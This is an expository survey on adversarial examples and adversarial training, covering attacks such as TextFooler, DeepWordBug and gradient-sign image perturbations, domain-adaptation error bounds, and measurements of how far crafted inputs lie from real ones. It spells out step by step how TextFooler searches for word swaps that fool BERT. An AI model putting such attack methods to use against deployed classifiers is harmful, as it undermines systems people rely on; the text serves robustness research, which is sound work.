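# How adversarial examples made for training differ from real inputs, and whether augmentation closes the gap

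## What crafted adversarial examples are and how they are used in training

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review or a digit from 0 to 9 to a picture of handwriting. Most classifiers learn from training data, a large set of inputs that already have the right label, and developers then measure their performance on test data that they held back. A classifier can score high on the test data and still make gross errors on inputs that differ only slightly from it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares the classifiers of its time to a Potemkin village, because they worked well on naturally occurring data but were unreliable on inputs that rarely occur naturally.

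A crafted adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately makes to cause a model error, either by hand or with a rule, a search or another model. A natural input comes from ordinary use or the world, and nobody made it to test or train a model. Developers often add crafted examples to the training data, hoping the model will also make fewer errors on natural inputs, but whether it does depends on how the two kinds of input differ.

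The correct label of an adversarial example must be known. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which covers attacks on language models used as classifiers, counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning and the model still misclassifies it. If the meaning could change, any edit that turned a bad review into a good one would qualify. Such edits are called counterfactuals. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to change a film review as little as possible so that the predicted sentiment flips. If the edit replaces "dull" with "gripping", the classifier should change its answer.

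### One film review, altered in four ways

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) uses the review phrase "poorly executed comedy" as an example. The crudest way to alter it is with a spelling rule that swaps, drops or replaces letters. An attack program called DeepWordBug applies such a rule to the words that most influence the model's decision, which could turn the phrase into "pKorly executed comedy". Readers can still tell that this is a complaint, but the classifier no longer recognizes the word it relied on.

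A search over synonyms leaves the spelling alone. TextFooler, the program that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs no access to the inside of the model, only the labels and confidence scores that come back from it. It works in steps:

1. It deletes each word of the review in turn and records how much the model's confidence in the right label drops. Words with a large effect go to the head of the queue.
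2. For the first word in the queue it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, and discards those of a different part of speech and those that pull the whole sentence too far from the original on an automatic similarity score.
3. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

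The phrase might become "faintly executed comedy", which a reviewer may or may not write. On sentences from film reviews, the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, fell from 86.0% to 11.5% after changes to about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from the search for the model's weak points rather than from the synonyms themselves.

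People can write adversarial examples by hand. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) asked paid online workers to choose a label and write a sentence that a sentiment model would get wrong but other people would get right. Five other people then labelled each sentence. Many workers attributed praise to someone else and then denied it. An invented example about the film is "They promised a polished comedy, and they were wrong." The sentences in the study were about businesses, and workers fooled the model about 19% of the time. Workers who edited a real sentence produced longer and more varied text, closer to natural sentences, than those who started from nothing.

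Text written by a person can still be artificial. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes the platform the workers used, calls such content "synthetic in nature" because annotators create it to trick a model. People may also make different changes than a program would. In an example from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), a reviewer had called a film one of the "dullest movies" they had seen. The human attacker replaced "dullest" with "simplest", and one of the automatic attacks replaced it with "deepest".

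The newest way is to prompt a language model to write hard cases. Given our phrase and its label, it might return "a comedy with the timing of a stopped clock" (again invented), which contains no plainly negative word. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a full pipeline for a different task, natural language inference, in which a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A large language model writes candidates, and the pipeline discards those that the target classifier gets right. Three other language models then check the labels of the rest, and only unanimous cases are kept. The paper tested two ways of choosing the examples in the prompt. Each produced about 30,000 candidates, of which 6,637 and 5,991 remained. The checking matters because newly written text has no human label, though a wrong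 label would still get through if all three models made the same mistake.

### Small changes to an image

The idea first drew wide attention with pictures, where the change can be too small to see. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the training cost with respect to the image: for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would make the model's answer worse. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

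$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $J$ the cost function and $\eta$ the change to the image. A small change to each pixel can have a large effect because the effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, was enough to change one photograph classifier's answer. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

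### From augmentation to the min-max formula

Augmentation means adding altered or newly made examples to the training data. Developers usually shift or crop pictures in ways they expect to see in the test set. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that crafted examples differ in that they are unlikely to occur naturally and are useful because they expose flaws in the model.

Adversarial training is augmentation in which the developer keeps making new examples throughout training, against the current state of the model. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish it from two procedures that take less computation. In adversarial retraining, the developer attacks the finished model once, adds the results to the original data and trains again. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer trains the model normally for some rounds, then on adversarial examples. Adversarial training takes more computation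 (they cite an estimate of 8 to 10 times that of normal training), but a model that has learned to handle earlier attacks may have new weak points that only fresh examples will expose. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) applies adversarial training to film reviews. After each round, a search finds new strings of words that cause errors, and these are added to the data for the next round.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard mathematical form:

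$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner step of the formula is the attack. It takes an input $x$ with label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and finds the change $\delta$, within a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, that makes the model's loss $L$ (its penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) as large as possible. The outer step is the training, which chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the average ($\mathbb{E}$) of this maximized loss over the data as small as possible.

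The single gradient step for images solves the inner problem only roughly. Mądry and colleagues used a better method, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the image back inside $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step takes it outside. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests (though it cannot prove) that attacks of this type would not find much higher losses. Text does not allow small steps, because a word such as "poorly" can only be replaced with another whole word, such as "faintly". For text, $\mathcal{S}$ is therefore a list of permitted substitutions, and a search such as TextFooler's replaces the gradient steps.

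A model that solves the problem well is guaranteed to be safe only against changes in $\mathcal{S}$ applied to inputs like those in $\mathcal{D}$. This guarantee also assumes that $y$ is still the right label after every permitted change, which is plausible when pixels change slightly but much less certain when a word is replaced with a synonym.

### Two aims

Neither $\mathcal{D}$ nor $\mathcal{S}$ necessarily resembles the inputs a model receives in use. The model's deployment distribution is the mix of inputs it receives in use, including those from real attackers. A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those the model receives later. A classifier trained on newspaper reviews faces a shift when it reads comments typed on phones, even if nobody is attacking it. A seller of fake reviews who tries out phrasings until one gets past the filter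 causes a different kind of shift.

A developer may train on crafted examples to reduce errors on ordinary inputs or to resist a person who is trying to cause errors. How often an input occurs naturally matters for the first aim, since a misspelling that turns up once in a million reviews hardly affects the error rate, but not for the second, since an attacker can keep sending a single phrasing that works. Natural inputs test the first aim, and real attacks test the second. When no record of real attacks exists, researchers use realistic attacks, whose outputs could exist as real objects. This requirement rules out some attacks on data other than images. In the data on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection, so an attack that alters each figure separately describes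 traffic that nobody could send.

Much of the early work is hard to place under either aim. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier in ordinary use is unlikely to face worst-case noise. They instead searched for altered inputs that a generative model trained on real data could produce, such as a handwritten digit with one stroke slightly thicker. On the security side, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no real case in which an attacker was limited to changes that people cannot see. It also argued that a loss of accuracy on ordinary test data should count as a loss of security.

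### Three tests for a claim of transfer

Transfer here means a gain on natural inputs, or on real attacks, that comes from training on crafted examples. (Jin and colleagues, like many others, use "transferability" to mean the tendency of an example made against one model to fool another.) Claiming transfer to ordinary use requires three measurements, each taken before and after adding the crafted examples to the training data. The first is clean accuracy, which is accuracy on the unaltered test data of the original task and shows any loss caused by the training. The second is a same-kind test, which uses new crafted examples from the method that supplied the training examples. Its score is a form of robust accuracy, which is accuracy under a stated attack. The third is a natural test, which uses natural inputs that the method did not produce. If the claim concerns security, real or realistic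 attacks that were not used in training replace the natural test.

Published results often test a retrained model only against the kind of attack it was trained on. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on film-review sentences that had fooled it, then attacked it again with the same program, and its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. They called the experiment preliminary, and it does not show whether the retrained model is any more accurate on actual reviews. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested their network on clean digits. Adversarial training cut its error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same size, which left error under attack at 86% to 90%, so the improvement depended on the adversarial direction of the change. But the clean digits came from the same collection as the training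 data, so the experiment did not test handwriting from other sources.

A gain on test examples made by the same method as the training examples proves little on its own, because a model can achieve it by learning patterns specific to that method. It may learn to read "pKorly" as "poorly" without getting any better at recognising sarcasm. It may also get worse on common inputs if the new training data draws it away from them. Potts and colleagues found that a model can improve on the first kind of test while getting worse on others, even when the hard examples are real sentences selected with the help of an earlier model. After training on such sentences, a new model scored 81.4 on held-out sentences from the same procedure, where the earlier model scored 33.3, which is chance level, by design. (The scale is F1, which runs to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false ones.) But the new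 model scored lower than the earlier one on separate test sets of Yelp reviews (73.1, down from 79.7) and Amazon reviews (72.5, down from 76.6). Not all of that drop is due to the hard examples, since the team had also cut the amount of Yelp and Amazon text in the training data and adopted a stricter definition of neutral.

Recent results from Kazoom and colleagues are more encouraging. They took a classifier trained on one collection of sentence pairs and trained it further on the language model's hard cases, mixed with original data. Its accuracy on that collection rose from 88.48% to 92.60%. On MultiNLI, a collection from several other genres, accuracy rose from 54.67% to 71.99%, and about 15 of those 17 points appeared even without the three judges. Adding paraphrases as extra data lowered both scores, so the gain does not come from just any additional text. The MultiNLI result shows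 a large transfer between datasets, but it is not quite a natural test, because people wrote the hypotheses in MultiNLI to order for training and testing models.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove that, under stated assumptions, training on one distribution must help or harm performance on another, but they need observation to tell whether a given model and its inputs meet those assumptions. They can also compare crafted and real inputs directly, by measuring differences in wording, fluency or position in a model's internal representation. Such measurements can show that the two kinds of input are far apart, but not how a model trained on one will perform on the other.

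Controlled experiments, in which researchers train the same model with and without crafted examples and keep everything else equal, are the best source of evidence about cause and effect. The results hold for the model, task and tests used, and may not hold for others. Comparing many models on the same natural tests shows whether a pattern is general, but the models usually differ in more than their use of crafted examples. Records of deployed systems are scarcer. Only they contain the real mix of inputs and the real attackers, but a company that updates a filter tends to change several things at once and rarely keeps the old version running for comparison.

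## Why training on one distribution may not help on another

### The training set as a mixture

A developer who adds crafted examples to a training set changes the distribution that the model learns from. Let $P$ be the distribution of the original data and $A$ that of the crafted examples. If crafted examples make up a share $w$ of the augmented set, the training distribution is

$$Q = (1-w)\,P + w\,A$$

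and training lowers a weighted average of two error rates, $(1-w)\,e_P(h) + w\,e_A(h)$, where $h$ stands for the classifier. The deployment distribution, $T$, does not appear in this average. The model makes fewer errors on $T$ only if what it learned from $P$ and $A$ also applies there.

Suppose 97% of the inputs in use resemble $P$ and 3% contain natural noise, such as typing errors. If the developer could copy natural noise perfectly, setting $w$ to 3% would make $Q$ the same as $T$. If the copy is poor, no value of $w$ will make them match, and a large $w$ can leave the training data further from $T$ than the original data were.

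In adversarial training, $A$ changes as the model does. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues amounts to setting $w$ to 1, so the model trains on an unaltered input only when no permitted change would raise the loss.

### A bound on the error in use

Domain adaptation is the part of learning theory that deals with a model that learns from one distribution, the source, and then works on another, the target. Its best-known result is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two labels and any classifier $h$ from a fixed family $H$, for instance all linear classifiers over a given vocabulary:

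$$e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

With augmentation, the source $S$ is the mixture $Q$. A developer can estimate $e_S(h)$, the error on data like the training data, from held-out examples.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares source and target inputs without using their labels. Take any two classifiers in $H$ and measure how often they disagree, once on source inputs and once on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce:

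$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h \neq h']\big|$$

If two classifiers agree on every crafted misspelling but disagree on half of the natural ones, the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. In this case, half the divergence between the crafted and natural distributions is at least 0.5.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. It is large if similar inputs have different labels in the two distributions, or if $H$ is too limited to handle both.

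To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $e_S(h) + e_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

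A developer can approximate the divergence by training a separate classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it separates them, the further apart the two distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with clothing as the target, and found that models trained on sources measured as further from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews.

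They also worked out how to weight source and target data when some labelled target examples are available. With values chosen to resemble their review data, ignoring the source data gives the best bound once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, even with unlimited source examples. More source data reduces random error but cannot remove the error caused by the difference between the distributions. By the same reasoning, crafted examples are most likely to help when labelled natural examples of the difficult kind are scarce.

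### Why the bound rarely predicts a result

A low upper bound on the error can guarantee that transfer will not go badly wrong, but a high one does not prove that it will. In practice the bound is often too high to be informative. For book and DVD reviews, Ben-David and colleagues measured a distance that was by itself well above 1/2, the error rate of guessing between two labels. They offered their curves as a guide to the shape of the true error and said they were not numerical estimates.

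In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) calculated four such bounds on images of digits and on X-rays. Few researchers had calculated any before. They picked tasks that suited the theory, in which both distributions shared a labelling rule and their inputs overlapped. All four bounds still exceeded 1, the highest possible error rate. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to choose the starting point of the calculation.

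Breitholtz and Johansson explain three further weaknesses of Ben-David and colleagues' bound for neural networks. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target data, and a developer with enough of it would hardly need the bound. The finite-sample version adds a penalty for the complexity of the family $H$, which is enormous for a large network. Finally, nobody can search all pairs of networks for the largest disagreement, and an incomplete search gives too low a value, so the result is no longer a safe upper bound.

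Much of the looseness comes from covering every classifier in the family when the developer cares about only one. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) starts from the finished model. It trains a second network, called a critic, to agree with that model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target inputs. The size of the disagreement gives a bound on the model's target error, provided that the true labels do not differ from the model's answers more than the critic's answers do. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that this training makes the critic too pessimistic where source and target overlap. They discounted disagreement in the overlap and obtained tighter bounds on several real datasets. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the accuracy of the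 calculation depends critically on how well the critic's training estimates the disagreement. Both methods also assume in practice that the same labelling rule applies to source and target, which augmentation with wrongly labelled examples would violate.

Another difficulty arises when the target contains kinds of input that the source lacks. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of how far the labels differ then has no definite value, because the source defines no label for those inputs. Their alternative measure pairs each source input mainly with nearby target inputs and compares the labels within each pair, so it can be estimated from labelled samples. However, their bound depends on how quickly the model's output can change as the input changes. If a tiny alteration can fool a model, its output changes very quickly,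 so the bound is likely to be loose for the models that developers want to repair.

### Four causes of failure

Crafted examples may not cover the regions where natural inputs lie. Crafted misspellings such as "pKorly" are not words, whereas a phone's autocorrect might turn "poorly" into "poetry", a real word in the wrong place. A classifier can learn to read every string of the first kind without learning anything about the second. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which two solutions meet the training objective perfectly but have radically different error rates on the target distribution. Unless the two distributions overlap or some further assumption holds, there is no way to tell from the data which solution is better.

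A common response is to train the model so that its internal representations of source and target data match. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that matching the inputs cannot supply label information that the source lacks. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a case in which the representations match and the source error is small, yet the model fails on the target because the typical features of each class have changed.

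Real images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this manifold. It also found adversarial examples on the manifold, and training on those improved accuracy on ordinary test images. Adversarial examples therefore leave the manifold because of how developers usually search for them, and a developer with a good enough model of real images can partly avoid this.

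The model may also learn patterns that the generation method leaves in its output but that natural inputs lack. Suppose a language model, asked for hard negative reviews, begins most of them with "While". A classifier can then score better on new examples from that language model by treating "While" as a sign of a negative review, but this won't help it classify reviews written by real people.

Training on one type of noise may help much less when the noisy images are slightly altered. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added Gaussian noise to the training photographs, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. On test photographs with the same type of noise, the classifier's accuracy was 67.5%,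 against 40.3% for a model trained without noise. On a public version of the noisy test set, stored as JPEG files with compression that is hard to see, the noise-trained model scored 40.3% and the other 36.6%, so the advantage from noise training fell from 27 points to less than 4.

Some of the changes an attack makes to an image contain real information about a class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well, even though people cannot perceive them and a small change can reverse them. In their best-known test, they altered pictures so that a model would assign them to another class, then labeled them with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet a new model trained on these pictures did well on ordinary ones. Adversarial training makes a model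 rely less on such patterns, which can lower its accuracy on natural inputs where they would have been useful. A follow-up, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), distinguishes these cases from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of model weights. Correcting such a blind spot does not necessarily teach the model anything about the world.

An edit can change the true label while the developer keeps the old one. The automatic attack that replaced "dullest" with "deepest" turned an insult into something close to praise. Suppose half the training set is crafted and a fifth of the crafted examples are mislabeled in this way. A tenth of all the training labels are then false, and they cluster around particular words, so the model learns that "deepest" signals a complaint. In the bound, $\lambda$ rises because no classifier can fit both the crafted labels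 and the natural ones. Testing on examples crafted the same way will not reveal the problem, since they contain the same mistakes and a model that has learned them scores higher. Counterfactual edits, which theorists have studied in a toy model, avoid this problem only if the editor changes the label along with the text.

Finally, training may use capacity on inputs that never occur. A network has limited parameters and training time, and whatever it uses to handle improbable inputs is not available for common ones. Ford and colleagues trained ImageNet models with noise of increasing strength. The mildest noise lowered accuracy on clean test photographs from 75.9% to 75.5%, and the strongest, eight times as large, lowered it to 72.4%. Accuracy on the clean training photographs also fell, from 91.5% to 84.6%. Competition for capacity would produce this drop, but noise also makes training images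 harder to memorise, which would lower training accuracy in any case. Some image models reduce the interference by normalising adversarial and clean pictures separately, so that the two kinds do not have to share the same internal scaling.

### When a gain on rare inputs pays for a loss on common ones

Even real transfer can leave a model worse off overall if the inputs it helps with are rare. Return to the deployment mix of 97% clean and 3% noisy inputs, with invented scores. The plain model classifies 95% of the clean inputs correctly and 60% of the noisy ones, so its overall accuracy is

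$$0.97 \times 95 + 0.03 \times 60 = 93.95\%$$

After augmentation, accuracy on clean inputs is 94.5%. If $a$ is the new accuracy on natural noise, augmentation pays only when

$$0.97 \times 94.5 + 0.03\,a > 93.95, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a > 76.2\% \text{ (approximately)}$$

Offsetting a loss of half a point on clean inputs therefore takes a gain of more than 16 points on noisy ones. In general, if a share $q$ of inputs is noisy, the gain on them must exceed the loss on clean inputs multiplied by $(1-q)/q$. If 10% of inputs were noisy, a gain of 4.5 points would offset the half-point loss. If fewer than about 1.2% were noisy, the model could not make up the loss even by classifying every noisy input correctly.

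Now suppose the developer tests only on newly crafted noise and sees accuracy rise from 60% to 85%. If accuracy on natural noise rises only to 70%, overall accuracy drops to about 93.77%, which means 185 more errors in every 100,000 inputs. The augmented model is more accurate overall only if more than about 65% of the 25-point gain carries over to natural noise.

The sum weights all errors equally and takes the 3% as fixed. The break-even point is lower if a mistake on a noisy input does more harm, as it might when a frightened person is typing fast to an emergency service. An attacker can also push the share above 3%, so a model that looked slightly worse on last month's traffic may do much better on next month's.

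### The case for transfer

There are also theoretical reasons to expect transfer, and the most developed concerns images. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed that small adversarial changes exist because of the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, and explored the idea on a simple dataset. Ford and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to real image classifiers and linked a model's error rate on images with random noise to the distance from an image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong.

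The link is exact if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Let the boundary lie at distance $d$ from a correctly classified image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The noise moves the image in all directions at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and along that single direction the noise again has standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and so

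$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$ and the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. The noise is much longer. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values, or about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change less than a hundredth as long as the random noise that causes an error 1% of the time.

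On this view, we should expect small adversarial changes to fool a model that still makes errors in noise. Moving those errors further away would take a very large improvement. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise at $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate would have to fall below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest error was more than 5 units from the input.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on several networks trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. Adversarial training and training with random noise each improved both the distance to the nearest error and accuracy in noise,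 with adversarial training improving distance more and random noise improving accuracy more.

One part of the argument holds for any boundary shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, if a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This is the same expression as before, and a flat boundary achieves this maximum. Once a model has reached that limit, its developer can move errors further from the noisy copies only by reducing the error rate in noise, so this kind of robustness necessarily transfers to random noise. The theorem covers only distance from the noisy copies, however. For distance from the clean image, the argument still needs a nearly flat boundary.

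The flat boundary was only an approximation, even in the networks that fitted well. For one ImageNet photograph, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for a particular wrong class found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong class found one at 0.024.

The clearest failure is that of the adversarially trained network Mądry and colleagues built for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network appears to have learned to force each pixel to black or white, which removes any change below a threshold. This protects it well against small changes to each pixel, but it doesn't move the decision boundary outwards in every direction, and the training left the network less accurate than an ordinary one on images with random noise. With one type of noise that affects individual pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network, and with Gaussian noise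 it was 78.2% against 96.9%.

Nor does the formula cover changes that differ from small random noise. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on a set of computer-made distortions:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, as in dim light | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
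| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Average of all distortions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Adversarial training does better on average, but the average gives every distortion equal weight. A camera used often in fog and rarely in dim light would do better with the ordinary network. The distortions were also all made by a program, so these results don't test the networks on natural ones.

Text has no counterpart to Gaussian noise, so the argument for transfer in text needs a different basis. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, considered a classifier that diagnoses patients from clinical notes. If one doctor sees most of the patients with a certain disease, the classifier may learn that doctor's writing style instead of the symptoms, and then fail at another hospital. To prevent this, they have a language model rewrite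 each note as each of the other doctors would have written it, with the diagnosis unchanged. They prove that if the rewrites are exact, training on them is equivalent to training on data in which style and diagnosis are unrelated. The best classifier for such data is equally accurate however a hospital assigns patients to doctors.

The rewrites cannot be exact, and the guarantee weakens as the generated notes differ more from what the doctors would have written. Feder and colleagues give the example of a doctor who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A naive program that imitates this doctor will add invented readings to other patients' notes. They reduced the problem by giving the language model more facts from the patient's record, and their classifiers were more accurate on data from outside the training distribution than those of competing methods.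 The proof requires that these facts account for everything that influences both who writes the note and what it contains. It also assumes rewrites of every note, so the guarantee would not apply to a pipeline that kept only the rewrites that fooled a classifier, because this selection would change their distribution again.

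## How far crafted examples lie from real inputs

In theory, transfer depends largely on how far the crafted examples lie from the inputs a model receives in use. Researchers can measure this distance before training, and have done so in most detail for synonym-swapping attacks, and more roughly for small images and for the prompts developers use to test the safety of language models.

### Instruments

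The most direct way to measure the gap is to ask people to label a crafted text, judge whether it means the same as the original, or guess whether a program has altered it. Their answers depend on the wording of the question. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues warn against a ready-made questionnaire about sentence similarity on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one contradicts the other. Researchers also need ratings of unaltered texts as a baseline, because readers suspect some of those too.

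Automatic checks are faster. LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader, applies thousands of hand-written grammar rules. To check meaning, a sentence encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is their similarity score, with a maximum of 1. Scores from TextFooler's encoder have a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity scores on a standard test, so the encoder can still make bad mistakes. TextFooler's checks accepted a version of a film review in which "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Sentences don't allow the exact checks that are possible for network traffic, such as whether the byte counts add up.

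Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. A string such as "pKorly" raises the score, but so does a real customer's slang or typing error. A fluent sentence with the opposite meaning may not raise it at all. Text from a language model often scores lower than text that people write, so a low perplexity is no proof that a crafted example resembles a real one.

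All these instruments score one text or one pair at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is large for two similar inputs and small for two different ones. A common choice is $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, calculated on embeddings, where $\sigma$ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent draws from the crafted distribution $A$, and $t$ and $t'$ independent draws from the deployment distribution $T$. Then

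$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,T) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,t)]$$

The three terms are the average similarity among crafted inputs, the average among real inputs and twice the average between the two sets. If $A$ and $T$ are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With invented averages of 0.6 among crafted inputs, 0.3 among real ones and 0.2 between them, the result is $0.6 + 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.5$. This number has no natural unit and depends on the kernel and the embedding. If the embedding doesn't encode spelling, for example, the result won't reflect differences in spelling. Even two random samples of the same real data rarely give exactly zero, so a measured gap is hard to interpret without the gap between two such samples for comparison.

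Finally, researchers can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, as Ben-David and colleagues did to approximate their divergence. On balanced sets, with equal numbers of crafted and real inputs, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The highest accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sup_{B}\,|A(B) - T(B)|$$

where $B$ is any set of possible inputs, and $A(B)$ and $T(B)$ are the shares of crafted and real inputs that fall in it. If a classifier scores 70% on new examples (and the sample is large enough to rule out luck), some kind of input must be at least 40 percentage points more common in one distribution than in the other. A score of 50% means that this classifier found no difference, though a better one might. A high score can have a trivial cause. If all the crafted reviews are in lower case and the real ones are not, a classifier can reach 100% without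 using anything about their content.

### What synonym attacks do to a sentence

Morris and colleagues described four kinds of constraint that an altered text may have to satisfy. They illustrated violations with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics:** the text must keep its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
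- **Grammaticality:** the change must not add errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- **Overlap:** the new text must stay close to the old one character by character, which rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's".
- **Non-suspicion:** readers must not suspect a change. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails here, although its meaning and grammar are intact.

Not every attacker needs all four. Someone who wants a copied paper to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who download an illegal PDF already know somebody altered it and do not mind as long as they can read it.

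Morris and colleagues then tested two attacks whose inventors claimed that the altered texts kept their meaning and grammar and did not arouse suspicion. They ran TextFooler against BERT, and they ran GeneticAttack, which repeatedly combines and mutates sets of synonym swaps, against an older type of network. They used IMDB film reviews for both attacks, and also Yelp reviews and single sentences from film reviews for TextFooler. For each attack and dataset, ten crowd workers judged each of 100 successful examples.

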